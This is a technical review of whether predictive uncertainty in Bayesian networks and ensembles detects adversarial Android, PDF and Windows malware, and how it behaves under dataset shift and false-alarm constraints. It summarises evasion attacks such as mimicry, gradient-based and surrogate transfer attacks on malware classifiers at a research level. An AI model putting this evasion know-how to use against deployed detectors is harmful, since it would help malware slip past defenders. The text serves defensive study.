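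Most of the other detectors gave low entropy to most of the newer apps, even as their accuracy fell. The paper's abstract says that uncertainty helps with distribution shift, but the section on later years concludes that calibrated detectors cannot cope with this shift effectively. The evidence for a benefit comes mainly from the VirusShare test and from the variational versions of two networks.

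### Attacks built against a surrogate

To create the attacks, Li and colleagues trained a surrogate, a separate DeepDrebin network with 160 units in each hidden layer instead of 200. They altered the feature vectors of the 1,112 malicious apps in the Drebin test set to fool the surrogate, then used obfuscation techniques to make matching changes to the real apps. This produced 1,100 altered apps for each of two attacks. The mimicry attack makes malware look more like benign apps. The "max" PGDs+GDKDE attack, which was much stronger, combines several searches guided by the surrogate's gradients.

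These were transfer attacks, so the attacker knew which features DeepDrebin uses and roughly how it is built, but did not have the trained network under test. The attacker also did not try to keep uncertainty low. The table shows the share of malicious apps each network detected, as a range over the six methods.

| Network | No attack | Mimicry | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 96.0–96.6% | 64.6–69.9% | 0% |
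| MultimodalNN | 96.8–97.8% | 84.3–89.6% | 0% |
| DeepDroid | 87.3–95.0% | 82.0–92.8% | 84.0–93.6% |
| Droidetec | 98.1–99.2% | 88.8–96.2% | 66.0–80.9% |

Under the stronger attack, DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN missed every altered app, whichever calibration method Li and colleagues used. This included variational inference, which had helped DeepDrebin so much on VirusShare.

### How certain the wrong answers were

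Ten of the twelve versions of DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN had exactly the same log-loss, 33.22, under the stronger attack. The other two used temperature scaling. Ten different detectors would be very unlikely to produce the same value unless something capped it.

For a malicious app, the log-loss is $-\log p$, which is infinite when $p$ is 0. Programmers usually prevent this by replacing very small probabilities with a fixed minimum. If the minimum is one in ten billion and the logarithm is to base 2, the largest possible loss is

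$$-\log_2\left(10^{-10}\right)=10\log_2 10\approx 33.22 .$$

This explanation is an inference, because the paper's formula specifies neither a minimum nor a logarithm base, but other evidence supports it. Li and colleagues discuss entropy thresholds close to 0.9, which are possible with base-2 logarithms but not with natural logarithms, where the maximum entropy for two classes is 0.693. The ten detectors also had a Brier score of 1.000, so their probabilities of "malicious" were almost zero. In the slides for their conference talk, Li and colleagues also describe attacked detectors as returning an "incorrect label with high confidence".

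If the inference is right, the detectors were almost perfectly certain that every altered app was benign, because the average loss equals the maximum. If a detector had given even one app a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious, the average over 1,100 apps would have fallen to 33.21.

The ten networks in the deep ensemble must also have agreed almost completely, because their average probability can be this small only if each network's probability is tiny. At $p=10^{-10}$, predictive entropy is about two billionths, and mutual information cannot be higher, so the defender had almost no disagreement to measure.

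Temperature scaling reduced the log-loss to 7.0 for DeepDrebin and 8.9 for MultimodalNN. Even then, DeepDrebin gave the altered apps an average probability of being malicious of only about 0.8%. At that probability, predictive entropy is about 0.05 out of a maximum of 0.69.

Temperature scaling also does not make adversarial apps easier to detect. Dividing every $a$ by the same $T$ raises the entropy of benign and adversarial apps alike, but does not change how they rank by entropy. Apart from rounding, an entropy alarm would therefore catch as many adversarial apps at a given false-alarm rate as before scaling.

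### Networks that read other features

The stronger attack hardly affected DeepDroid. With dropout, DeepDroid caught slightly more of the altered apps (93.6%) than of the originals (92.6%). Li and colleagues explain that the attack targeted DeepDrebin, which does not read the instruction sequence that DeepDroid uses. Preserving the malware's function still required some changes to the instructions, so most versions of DeepDroid did slightly worse.

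MultimodalNN shows that using extra features is not enough. It uses instructions too, but it also uses permissions, strings and function calls, which overlap with Drebin's features. The attack probably changed those inputs so much that they outweighed the rest. Droidetec, which uses only function calls, did better than MultimodalNN but worse than DeepDroid. An ensemble did help Droidetec, raising the share of altered apps caught from 66% to 81%.

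These results don't show that DeepDroid is robust in general. Li and colleagues built no attacks against the other three networks because they found no effective way to, so they never tested DeepDroid against attacks that target instruction sequences. DeepDroid also did badly without an attack. The uncalibrated version missed 8.5% of the malware in the Drebin test set, compared with 3.9% for DeepDrebin, and its 53% accuracy on VirusShare was the lowest of any network.

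DeepDrebin classified the altered apps as benign with certainty, while DeepDroid classified most of them as malicious. Comparing networks that use different features could therefore reveal an attack that ten copies of one network miss. Li and colleagues did not test this, and a defender would also need to know how often the two networks classify benign apps differently.

### Does this rule out uncertainty as an alarm?

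Li and colleagues conclude that predictive uncertainty is not effective for detecting adversarial examples. Their attack results support a narrower claim, because they include accuracy, log-loss, Brier score and calibration error on malicious apps, but not how well entropy or any other measure separates the altered apps from benign ones. Doan and colleagues later measured that separation and got much better results with some Bayesian networks.

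The missing comparison probably would not have shown that an alarm for high entropy works against the stronger attack. To catch the altered apps with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm would need the detector to be even more certain about 99% of the benign apps than it is about the altered ones. An uncalibrated network might be that certain about many benign apps, but it is hard to imagine a well-calibrated one giving nearly all of them a less than one-in-ten-billion chance of being malicious.

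The published figures are not enough to tell whether an alarm that flags unusually *low* entropy would work. If benign apps typically received a malware probability of 0.001, an app that received one in ten billion would stand out. But the alarm would flag far too many benign apps if many of them also received probabilities near zero, as the uncalibrated networks' zero entropies on VirusShare suggest.

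The calibration error is particularly hard to interpret here. When every test app is malicious, a detector gets a calibration error of zero only if it gives every app a probability of 1. A detector that responded to an attack with a probability of 0.5 would get an error of 0.5, even though a defender wants that caution.

Under the mimicry attack, for example, DeepDrebin's calibration error was almost the same without calibration (0.334) as with variational inference (0.320), but its log-loss fell from 4.78 to 1.03. Assuming base-2 logarithms, we can roughly estimate the probability of being malicious that each detector gave the apps it missed. The geometric average was less than 0.03% for the uncalibrated network and at least 9% with variational inference.

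Variational DeepDrebin was thus somewhat uncertain about many of the altered apps it missed. Averaged the same way, the probability it gave benign apps in the Drebin test set of being malware was about 3%. An entropy alarm might therefore have done better than chance against mimicry, but these averages cannot show how many altered apps it would have caught at a low false-alarm rate.

The later *MalCertain* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the remaining uncertainty to correct a detector's errors. It trains a second model to predict from several uncertainty measures whether the detector's answer is wrong, and reverses the answers predicted to be wrong. In a test on 800 altered apps, all of which DeepDrebin and a multimodal network had missed, it recovered between 5% and 26% of the apps for DeepDrebin and between 2% and 94% for the multimodal network, depending on the second model's learning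 algorithm.

The uncertainty measures must have retained some trace of the attack, at least for the multimodal network, but the result depended heavily on the choice of algorithm. This test also contained only malware, so a system that reversed every "benign" answer would have scored 100%.

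## Bayesian networks and model disagreement on Android, PDF and Windows malware

When Li and colleagues attacked ensembles of ten networks, the networks in each ensemble agreed almost perfectly on the wrong answer. Doan and colleagues instead trained networks to differ from one another, and disagreement among these networks separated altered Android malware from benign apps with an AUC above 0.97 for every attack the team tried.

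Doan and colleagues hypothesize that small changes that keep malware working tend to move it into regions the training data doesn't cover, where equally good networks can disagree. A defender can use this disagreement to detect the malware only if the defender's own networks disagree in those regions, and the methods the paper compares differ greatly in how much their networks do.

### Ten networks that push each other apart

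The comparison covered five detectors with the same basic design: a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, a deep ensemble, and Stein variational gradient descent. All except the single network made ten predictions per file.

Like a deep ensemble, Stein variational gradient descent starts with ten networks that have different random weights, but it trains them together. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights of network $i$ and $\ell(\theta_i)$ its error on the current batch of training files. Each training step has three parts.

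1. Compute the gradient $\nabla\ell(\theta_i)$ for every network. This is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the error fastest.
2. Measure the similarity of every pair of networks, $k_{ij}=\exp\left(-\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert^2/2h^2\right)$, where $h$ is the median distance between pairs. Identical networks have a similarity of 1, and it falls towards 0 as they move apart.
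3. Update every network using

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}k_{ij}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_j)+\frac{\epsilon\gamma}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}k_{ij}\,\frac{\theta_i-\theta_j}{h^2},$$

where $n=10$, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push.

The first sum reduces the error. Each network follows its own gradient at full weight and the gradients of the others in proportion to their similarity to it, which is about 0.61 for a pair at the median distance. The second sum moves each network away from the others. This push is strongest between networks about $h$ apart and fades at much larger distances. If $\gamma$ were zero, all ten networks could settle on the same solution. In a deep ensemble, each network trains alone, and the networks differ only because of their random initializations.

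Training pushes the ten networks' weights apart, but detection depends on how much their outputs disagree. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes a network's weights but not its output, so the networks can have very different weights and still agree on every file. For images, Deng (2021), in *LiBRe*, directly trained a network to be uncertain about randomly perturbed pictures, on the grounds that purely Bayesian uncertainty may be unreliable for adversarial ones.

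The title of Doan and colleagues' paper says that Bayesian models detect adversarial malware "for free", meaning without the loss of accuracy that usually comes from training on attacks. This is nearly true, since the Stein networks caught 91.7% of the malware in unaltered Android apps, compared with 93.1% for the single network and 93.5% for the deep ensemble. The defender must also train and run ten networks instead of one.

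### Results on Android

Doan and colleagues trained the networks on Drebin's features from about 152,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, about 15,000 of them malicious. To create working adversarial apps, they ran Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on more than 4,600 real malicious apps that their base network had detected. They also attacked feature vectors directly with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a vector in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and then brings it back within a budget. For features that are either 0 or 1, the budget is the number of features that may change.

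The table shows the AUC for separating altered malware from benign apps. The AUC is based on mutual information for all models except the single network, which uses predictive entropy because there is no disagreement between models to measure.

| Detector | Working apps, budget 30 | Working apps, budget 90 | Vectors, budget 30 | Vectors, budget 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.696 | 0.527 | 0.136 | 0.122 |
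| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.679 | 0.631 | 0.177 | 0.159 |
| Variational inference | 0.766 | 0.747 | 0.186 | 0.168 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.938 | 0.892 | 0.745 | 0.543 |
| Stein | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.979 |

The single network's entropy was barely better than guessing against working apps at budget 90. Its AUC of 0.136 against vectors means the network was usually more certain about the altered malware than about benign apps. Dropout and variational inference did almost as badly, even though both are Bayesian methods. The deep ensemble beat chance, but its advantage nearly disappeared as the budget grew. Only the Stein networks remained reliable in all four columns.

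Two other attacks on feature vectors, bit coordinate ascent and the Grosse attack, were much easier to detect. Both can only add features (Li and Li, 2020, *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*). With budgets of 5 to 15, even the single network had an AUC between 0.69 and 0.76, and the Stein networks had an AUC between 0.97 and 0.999. In a single network, the warning sign is therefore high entropy for these two attacks but low entropy for projected gradient descent, while in the Stein networks it is high uncertainty for all of them.

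The choice of uncertainty measure mattered less than the choice of networks. For the Stein networks, mutual information beat predictive entropy in every Android test, but by less than two percentage points. For dropout on working apps at budget 90, predictive entropy did better, with an AUC of 0.705 compared with 0.631 for mutual information. Mutual information helped most with variational inference against the two additive attacks. At budget 10, for example, it raised the AUC against bit coordinate ascent from 0.784 to 0.961.

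These results fit the idea that altered malware falls in regions with little training data. A single network can be very confident in such a region, while ten sufficiently different networks extrapolate differently and so disagree. But Doan and colleagues did not measure how much training data lay near the altered apps. They could have compared each altered app's distance from its nearest training examples with the same distance for benign test apps. Without that comparison, the disagreement is indirect evidence for the explanation.

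### PDF and Windows files

For PDFs, Doan and colleagues used about 17,000 clean and 12,000 malicious documents from the Contagio collection and again altered feature vectors. At a budget of 7, the Stein networks had an AUC of 0.821 by mutual information, compared with 0.737 for the ensemble and 0.594 for the single network. At a budget of 8, the AUCs were 0.926, 0.762 and 0.653.

The Stein networks again did best. At a budget of 7, variational inference had an AUC of 0.751, slightly higher than the ensemble's. The Stein networks did noticeably worse at that budget than they had on Android, but their AUC rose by about ten points when the attacker's budget was slightly larger, possibly because larger changes move a document further from the training data. However, two neighbouring budgets are too few to establish a trend, and on Android the ensemble's AUC fell as the budget for projected gradient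 descent grew.

For Windows, the researchers trained networks on EMBER and tested them on 1,001 adversarial files that another group had released. They present this as evidence that the approach carries over to another type of malware. Doan, Yang and colleagues had tested the same files in 2023 in *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*, and their results suggest that the Windows test was easier than the Android ones. A decision-tree classifier caught only 11.2% of the files, but an ordinary neural network with no special training caught 74.9%, and Stein networks without adversarial training caught 83.1%.

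Most of these files therefore probably did not evade the kind of network tested in 2024. An uncertainty alarm adds protection only for malware that the classifier labels benign, but an AUC over all 1,001 files mixes successful evasions with failed ones. A separate AUC for the files that each detector missed would have been more informative.

### Where useful disagreement comes from

Doan and colleagues attribute the Stein networks' success to their diversity. They measured diversity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's prediction and the average prediction, averaged over the working adversarial apps at budget 90. The Stein networks were the most diverse and the deep ensemble came second, ahead of dropout and variational inference.

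This support is weaker than it appears because the divergence is the same quantity as mutual information. Finding that the most "diverse" method has the highest mutual information on adversarial apps therefore just restates the detection result. To show that diversity is the cause, one would need to measure it on other data, such as ordinary test apps, and check whether it predicts detection, or vary $\gamma$ while keeping everything else fixed.

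In an older experiment, *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) directly varied the source of disagreement among the members of an ensemble that votes on PDFs. If between 25% and 75% of the members vote "malicious", the system labels the file "uncertain". They built ensembles of 100 support vector machines and tested them on two sets of 100 malicious PDFs that an attack had altered to fool a single support vector machine.

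When each machine was trained on all the files but only a random 10% of the features, the ensemble labelled 99 of the PDFs in one set and 92 in the other as malicious or uncertain, but it also labelled 7 of 100 benign PDFs uncertain. When each machine was trained on all the features but only a random part of the files, the ensemble labelled every altered PDF benign because the machines made the same mistake. Varying the features worked better because it forced the attacker to imitate benign files in many more respects.

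Doan and colleagues' ten Stein networks all use the same features, so their result shows that different weights can produce enough disagreement to counter some attacks. Smutz and Stavrou's result, and the instruction-based network that resisted Li and colleagues' strongest attack, suggest that different features are a more reliable source of disagreement.

Smutz and Stavrou also measured how often PDFrate, a detector made of 1,000 decision trees, labels benign documents from a real network uncertain. Its larger version did so for only 0.46% of roughly 100,000 documents. It labelled 92 of 100 altered PDFs uncertain and 7 benign when the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but not the training files. Narrowing the uncertain band to votes between 35% and 65% reduced the uncertain benign documents to 0.26% but let 12 attacks through.

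The trees' votes gave less protection against better-informed or better-hidden attacks. When the attacker also knew the training files of PDFrate's smaller version, 33 of 100 altered PDFs passed as benign. In another test, the malicious content sat in a part of the file that PDFrate could not read, and 81 of 100 files passed as benign even with the larger version. The features contained little trace of the malware, so the trees had little basis for disagreement.

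### What the attacks were aimed at

Doan and colleagues assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, including the target model's weights. The AUCs above are much more impressive if the attacker used that knowledge against all ten Stein networks than if the attacker fooled one network and the defender then used ten others for detection.

The working adversarial apps were probably generated against the base network, which would make this a transfer attack on the Stein networks. The researchers started from malware that the base network had detected, say they generated a single set of adversarial apps because the attack is slow, and then evaluated the detectors on that set. For projected gradient descent, the paper does not specify whether the attack followed the gradient of one network, of each detector in turn, or of the average over a detector's ten predictions.

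At budget 90, the Stein networks' predictive entropy alone detected projected gradient descent attacks with an AUC of 0.973. Entropy is high only when the average prediction is well away from both 0 and 1, so the attack usually did not make the ten networks jointly confident that the malware was benign. Either the attack was designed to do something else, or it was designed to move the average and failed.

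The 2023 paper gives some evidence that such an attack can succeed. Doan and colleagues attacked Stein networks by following the gradient averaged over the networks. These networks had also been trained on adversarial vectors, which should have made them harder to fool than the ones from 2024. At the largest budget, they still missed 47% of the altered malware on EMBER and 77% on SOREL-20M, a collection of 20 million Windows files. An attack on the average can therefore fool diverse networks together, though the features and budgets differ from those in the Android tests, and the paper gives detection rates rather than uncertainties.

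The attacks in the 2024 paper were designed only to get a "benign" label, and none took uncertainty into account. The paper therefore does not cover an adaptive attacker who also tries to keep the networks in agreement. On images, adaptive attacks and stronger non-adaptive ones defeated most uncertainty alarms that had looked good at first. Doan and colleagues claim that uncertainty makes a model harder to attack than a single network, but explicitly do not claim that it is a strong defence on its own. They also note that their approximation of the posterior is still coarse.

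Every AUC compares altered malware with benign files, not with ordinary malware, so the results do not show that the alteration caused the uncertainty. The Stein networks missed about 8% of ordinary Android malware, and their predictions may have been uncertain for much of the ordinary malware they detected.

Doan and colleagues trained networks on the original Drebin collection, whose malware dates from 2010 to 2012, and tested them on 1,000 malicious apps from 2022 and 2023. Uncertainty, especially predictive entropy, was visibly higher on the newer apps, although nobody had altered them to fool these networks. The researchers present this as a useful way to detect distribution shift, but it also means that high uncertainty does not by itself indicate an attack. The newer set contained no benign apps, so the test cannot show whether new benign software would also produce high uncertainty.

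Even detectors with the best AUCs can miss many altered apps when false alarms must be rare. If uncertainty scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.973 would mean catching about 65% of altered apps at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 35% at 0.1%. The actual detection rates may be higher or lower.

### Can vectors stand in for files?

Most of the attacks in the 2024 paper changed vectors rather than files. Doan and colleagues justify this with the 2023 paper's theorem that adversarial files correspond to a subset of adversarial vectors.

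If a working file $z'$ fools the classifier, its vector $\Phi(z')$ does too, because the classifier receives only the vector. If the rules for changing files are at least as strict as the rules for changing vectors, the feature-space attacker could also have used that vector. So if no permitted vector can fool a classifier, no permitted file can.

A security guarantee for feature vectors extends to working files only if changes to those files are limited at least as strictly. A change that keeps a file working often adds side-effect features, which could push the file's vector past the defender's budget. A classifier that was secure against changes to at most 30 features would have no guarantee against a working app in which 40 features changed.

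The theorem also concerns perfect robustness, while experiments measure detection rates. If an attack can produce 1,000 adversarial vectors, of which 20 correspond to working files, a detector that catches 98% of the vectors might miss exactly those 20. High detection of vectors therefore does not guarantee high detection of files. In a mild example from the Android results, the Stein networks' AUC at budget 90 was slightly lower on working apps than on vectors, while every other detector did better on the working apps.

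Doan and colleagues originally used the theorem to justify adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered malware with the correct label. Creating millions of working adversarial files is impractical, so they created adversarial vectors instead and trained Stein networks on them. They compared these networks with a single adversarially trained network. The budget here is the largest change allowed to any one feature.

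| Test | Single network, adversarially trained | Stein networks, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER vectors, budget 0.1 | 64.0% | 78.0% |
| EMBER vectors, budget 0.3 | 42.8% | 52.6% |
| SOREL-20M vectors, budget 0.1 | 47.7% | 62.9% |
| SOREL-20M vectors, budget 0.3 | 13.3% | 23.1% |
| 7,137 real malicious files with added padding | 92.6% | 99.9% |
| The 1,001 released Windows adversarial files | 91.8% | 99.9% |

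The last two rows of the table support the claim that training on vectors can help against real files. The 99.9% figure should not be read as general security, because stronger attacks on vectors in the same table still often succeeded.

The 2023 paper also proves a limit on how much an attack can raise the error rate. The limit is small when a network gives similar, confident predictions before and after the attack alters a file. If the network outputs 0.99 for both versions of a malicious file, the limit is about 5 percentage points. If the output falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the limit is about 99 points, which rules out almost nothing. The proof gives a reason to keep the two predictions close during training, but it does not guarantee that they will stay close under a new attack.

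### Why the two Android studies disagree

Li and colleagues rejected uncertainty as a way to detect adversarial examples, while Doan and colleagues found it highly effective, but their results agree more than their conclusions do.

Doan and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found that a single network, dropout and variational inference fail against a strong attack on Drebin features. In Doan and colleagues' tests, all three had AUCs below 0.2 under projected gradient descent. In Li and colleagues' tests, all three gave wrong answers with near-total certainty under the stronger attack. The студies differ on ensembles of separately initialised networks, and on Stein networks, which the 2021 study did not include.

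The difference in measures cannot explain it. Li and colleagues did not calculate an AUC, but their ensemble gave the wrong answer with near-total certainty, which leaves almost no entropy or mutual information for an alarm to detect.

The type of approximation also cannot explain why the results for deep ensembles differ. Both studies trained ten networks from different random starts on Drebin features. The networks in one study disagreed enough to give AUCs of 0.54 to 0.94 against the two main attacks, while those in the other hardly disagreed. The difference must come from the attacks, the training data or the details of the networks.

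The attacks are the most likely cause. The stronger attack of 2021, by Li and Li, combined several gradient searches with a method that moves altered malware into the region where benign files lie. That contradicts the 2024 paper's premise that altered malware ends up where training data are scarce. If an attack can reach a region full of benign examples, the networks are likely to agree that the file is benign, however different their weights are.

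Li and Li also let the attacker maximise the classifier's error instead of stopping at the decision boundary, and the 2021 study reports no limit on how many features could change. Doan and colleagues allowed at most 90 changes. Their deep ensemble's AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.543 as the limit for projected gradient descent rose from 30 to 90, so a higher limit might have brought it close to the collapse that Li and colleagues saw. The Stein networks showed no such decline over that range.

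The attacker's knowledge does not easily explain the difference, because Li and colleagues' attacker had only a surrogate network yet did more damage than Doan and colleagues' attacker, who nominally had full knowledge. The 2024 networks were also trained on a newer and larger collection. The direction of this effect is hard to predict, since more data could leave fewer gaps or make the networks more uncertain in the gaps that remain.

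Researchers could settle much of the question inexpensively by training ten Stein networks on the 2021 training data, using the 2021 network design, and running them on the 1,100 working apps from Li and colleagues' stronger attack. If the Stein networks disagreed about those apps while the deep ensemble did not, the better approximation would explain the 2024 success. If the Stein networks also classified the apps as benign, that success would depend on the choice of attack.

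A full comparison would run both studies' attacks on all five kinds of detector, with the same data and budgets. For each detector, the attacker would target a surrogate, then the detector's average prediction, then both that average and the uncertainty. The researchers would report how well uncertainty separates successful evasions from benign apps and from ordinary malware, and how many of these evasions it catches at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. If the Stein networks did well against the surrogate attack but failed when the attacker targeted their average, their advantage would come from the attacker not knowing the other networks.

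## Uncertainty on new malware families, and the cost of false alarms

Classifiers can be uncertain about files that nobody altered to fool them. Doan and colleagues' networks, for example, were uncertain about malware from a later decade. A defender who uses uncertainty as an alarm for attacks needs to know what else triggers it and how often.

### New families and ordinary mistakes

Malware analysts group related samples into families. In *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) tested whether uncertainty rises on Windows malware from families absent from the training data. They used the second version of the EMBER dataset, which has 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files. Half of each set is malicious, and the test files all first appeared later than the training files.

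They built three detectors:

- Bayesian MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes and makes 16 predictions with Monte Carlo dropout.
- A logistic regression that checks for 94,225 eight-byte sequences, also with 16 dropout predictions.
- An ensemble of 16 LightGBM models, which are sets of decision trees, trained on EMBER's features from different random seeds.

They measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information and aleatoric uncertainty by the average entropy of the individual predictions. For all three detectors, both measures were mostly higher on files the detector misclassified than on files it classified correctly.

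Only 363 of the test files came from new families. MalConv and the LightGBM ensemble were mostly more uncertain about these files than about malware from familiar families. The logistic regression mostly was not, probably because the predictions of such a simple model can't disagree much.

Because this comparison is between two groups of malware, it supports using uncertainty to decide which malicious files an analyst should study first, but it doesn't show that new families stand out from benign software. Files from new families were also rare compared with ordinary mistakes. The LightGBM ensemble was 94% accurate, so it misclassified about 12,000 test files. Even an alarm that flagged every error and every file from a new family, with no false alarms, would mostly have flagged errors on files outside those families.

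### Unknown programs and overlapping classes

Hardware-based detectors look for signs of malware in how the processor behaves while a program runs. Kumar, Chawla and Mukhopadhyay (2021), in *Towards Improving the Trustworthiness of Hardware based Malware Detector*, tested uncertainty on two datasets of such behaviour. One records how a chip changes its voltage and clock speed to manage power. The other comes from performance counters, which count events inside a processor core.

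Kumar and colleagues set aside some applications in each dataset as unknown and trained ensembles on the rest. Each member of an ensemble learned from a different random resample of the training data and voted "benign" or "malicious". The uncertainty score was the entropy of the votes.

On the power-management data, a random forest with a threshold of 0.40 rejected about 95% of the unknown applications and fewer than 5% of the known ones. An ensemble of support vector machines rejected only 40% of the unknown applications at a threshold that rejected no known ones. Kumar and colleagues explain that these machines rarely disagreed because resampling the data barely changed them. Smutz and Stavrou had the same problem with support vector machines on PDFs.

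On the performance-counter data, the ensembles were as uncertain about known applications as about unknown ones. In a two-dimensional plot of the training data, benign and malicious programs overlapped, and the unknown applications fell in the same region. Rejecting uncertain predictions still improved the random forest's results, mainly by reducing false positives.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell whether uncertainty comes from overlapping classes or from missing data. Mutual information would not have helped. Each ensemble member's vote is either 0 or 1 and so has zero entropy, which makes mutual information equal to predictive entropy. To separate the two sources, the defender would need each member's probability as well as its vote.

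Earlier work also treated uncertain files separately. Backes and Nauman's *LUNA* (2017) applied Bayesian logistic regression to the Drebin apps and added extra classes for uncertain decisions. It also used the distribution of the model's weights to explain decisions.

### Packed software

Packing compresses or obscures a program's code. Malware authors use it to evade static analysis, and legitimate companies use it to protect their intellectual property. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025) trained detectors on EMBER and tested them on a collection of mainly packed files, 232,415 malicious and 109,030 benign.

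The paper's best detector combined LightGBM with ten neural networks. On EMBER, its F1 score was 99.5%. F1 combines recall (the share of malware that a detector catches) with precision (the share of its "malicious" labels that are correct). On the packed collection, the reported F1 was 72%, but the precision and recall in the same table imply about 83%, which is still a large drop. On another collection, from 2019 and 2020, F1 was 99.1%, so newer files were much less of a problem than packed ones.

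Yumlembam and colleagues then used the ten networks' uncertainty to decide which predictions to reject. On the packed collection, the rate of wrongly accepted predictions was 16%, down from 22.8% with an earlier method based on the detector's probability. Uncertainty was useful even though the files were not designed to fool these particular detectors. If the goal had been to detect only attacks, the same rejections would have counted as false alarms.

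Yumlembam and colleagues also tried PriorNet, a single network trained to give high uncertainty on unfamiliar files. The training requires examples of such files, and representative ones are hard to find, so they used adversarial feature vectors instead. This trains the network to respond to attacks and unfamiliar files in the same way. PriorNet did worse than the ensemble on the packed files, and they suspect the main reason was its dependence on these substitute examples.

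### Thirty months of new apps

For uncertainty to be useful, it must continue to identify mistakes as software changes. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) introduces AURORA, a framework for testing this. AURORA measures how well a detector's uncertainty ranks its errors, whether rejecting uncertain predictions improves performance on the rest, and whether both stay stable over time. It also tracks how many files the detector sends to analysts.

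The main test used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, with about nine benign apps for every malicious one. The detectors learned from the 2021 apps. After each later month, they received the correct labels for 400 apps they were uncertain about. Herzog and colleagues reported results for the 30 months from July 2022.

The ten classifiers were Drebin, DeepDrebin, a random forest, MalCertain, two designed to resist attacks (SecSVM and RAMDA) and four designed for changing data (HCC, CADE, DRMD and TIF). Herzog and colleagues tested sixteen scores in total. These were two uncertainty scores each for HCC and CADE, one for each of the other eight classifiers, and four versions of Transcendent, which measures how unusual an app looks compared with labelled examples of its predicted class.

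The table shows six of them. The last column gives the chance that a misclassified app has a higher uncertainty than a correctly classified one, for the first six months and the last six months of the test.

| Detector and score | F1, all apps | F1 after rejection | Share of errors among the 400 most uncertain apps | Chance that an error ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, output probability | 38.5% | 31.1% | 30.3% | 0.72, then 0.65 |
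| DeepDrebin with Transcendent | 38.4% | 45.4% | 26.7% | 0.71, then 0.61 |
| HCC, output probability | 39.1% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 0.64, then 0.65 |
| HCC, comparison with similar training apps | 39.1% | 43.2% | 17.2% | 0.62, then 0.48 |
| DRMD | 43.5% | 43.6% | 30.6% | 0.74, then 0.62 |
| MalCertain | 29.7% | 24.7% | 28.4% | 0.67, then 0.64 |

For each of the sixteen scores, the 400 most uncertain apps included at most a third of a month's errors. Picking 400 apps at random would have found 11.7%. Thirteen of the sixteen scores became worse at ranking errors over time. Some detectors' most confident predictions were also often wrong. With CADE's own score, which measures distance from the centre of each class, 16.8% of the most confident 1% of predictions were wrong, about twice the typical overall error rate.

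Rejecting uncertain predictions lowered F1 on the remaining apps for nine of the sixteen scores. This can happen if many of the rejected predictions are correct detections. Suppose a detector catches 40 of 100 malicious apps and wrongly flags 20 benign ones, for an F1 of 50%. If it then rejects 20 correct detections and 10 false alarms, F1 falls to 36%, even though a third of the rejected predictions are wrong.

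The two HCC rows in the table come from the same predictions, so the choice of score alone determined whether rejection helped. A score that mostly flags borderline "malicious" labels would be little help against attacks, which succeed by getting a "benign" label.

On three older Android datasets, however, F1 mostly stayed fairly stable or improved. But the uncertainty score can get worse even when F1 does not. On one of these datasets, with 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose while the chance that a wrong prediction received a higher uncertainty score than a correct one fell from 0.76 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

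Herzog and colleagues found that many of the detectors' mistakes had low uncertainty, even though no attacker was trying to keep it low. They studied natural change, not deliberate attacks on the detectors, so their results don't show how any of these scores would respond to an adversarial malware example.

### One score, several causes

A high uncertainty score can mean that a file is an adversarial malware example, belongs to a new malware family, is an unusual benign program, or has features that benign and malicious files share, but it does not show which.

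Mutual information can help rule out the last possibility, because it stays low when every model gives a probability near 0.5. It cannot separate the other three, because in each case the models' predictions may differ for the same reason, a lack of similar training data. Better approximations of the posterior would not solve this, because even an exact posterior captures only the uncertainty that remains after training, not why a file is unfamiliar.

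The ambiguity matters less if the defender responds the same way in every case. An analyst might want to examine a new family as much as an attack, and running the file in an isolated environment could help with either. The ambiguity is a bigger problem if the defender wants to block the file automatically or claim that uncertainty detects attacks.

Laboratory tests will understate false alarms if their benign files resemble the benign training files, because a deployed detector also receives new, packed or rare programs, which trigger more false alarms. A fair test would include such programs and report the false-alarm rate on them separately.

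### A million files

Suppose a defender receives 1,000,000 files, 100 of which are adversarial malware examples, and has an alarm that catches 90% of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the alarm raises 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. If $\pi$ is the share of adversarial files, $t$ the share of them that the alarm catches and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

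$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

If checking a flag takes ten minutes, the first row means almost 1,700 hours of work to find 90 files, and the second about 180 hours. Some of the false flags may be ordinary malware, which could still be worth finding, but most of the files are probably benign. Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate that benign files on a network outnumber malicious ones by 80 to 1.

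Overlooking this arithmetic is called the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the warning about it in intrusion detection to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson. Erbacher argues that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be, and that most machine-learning detectors have rates around 1%, with rare exceptions around 0.1%.

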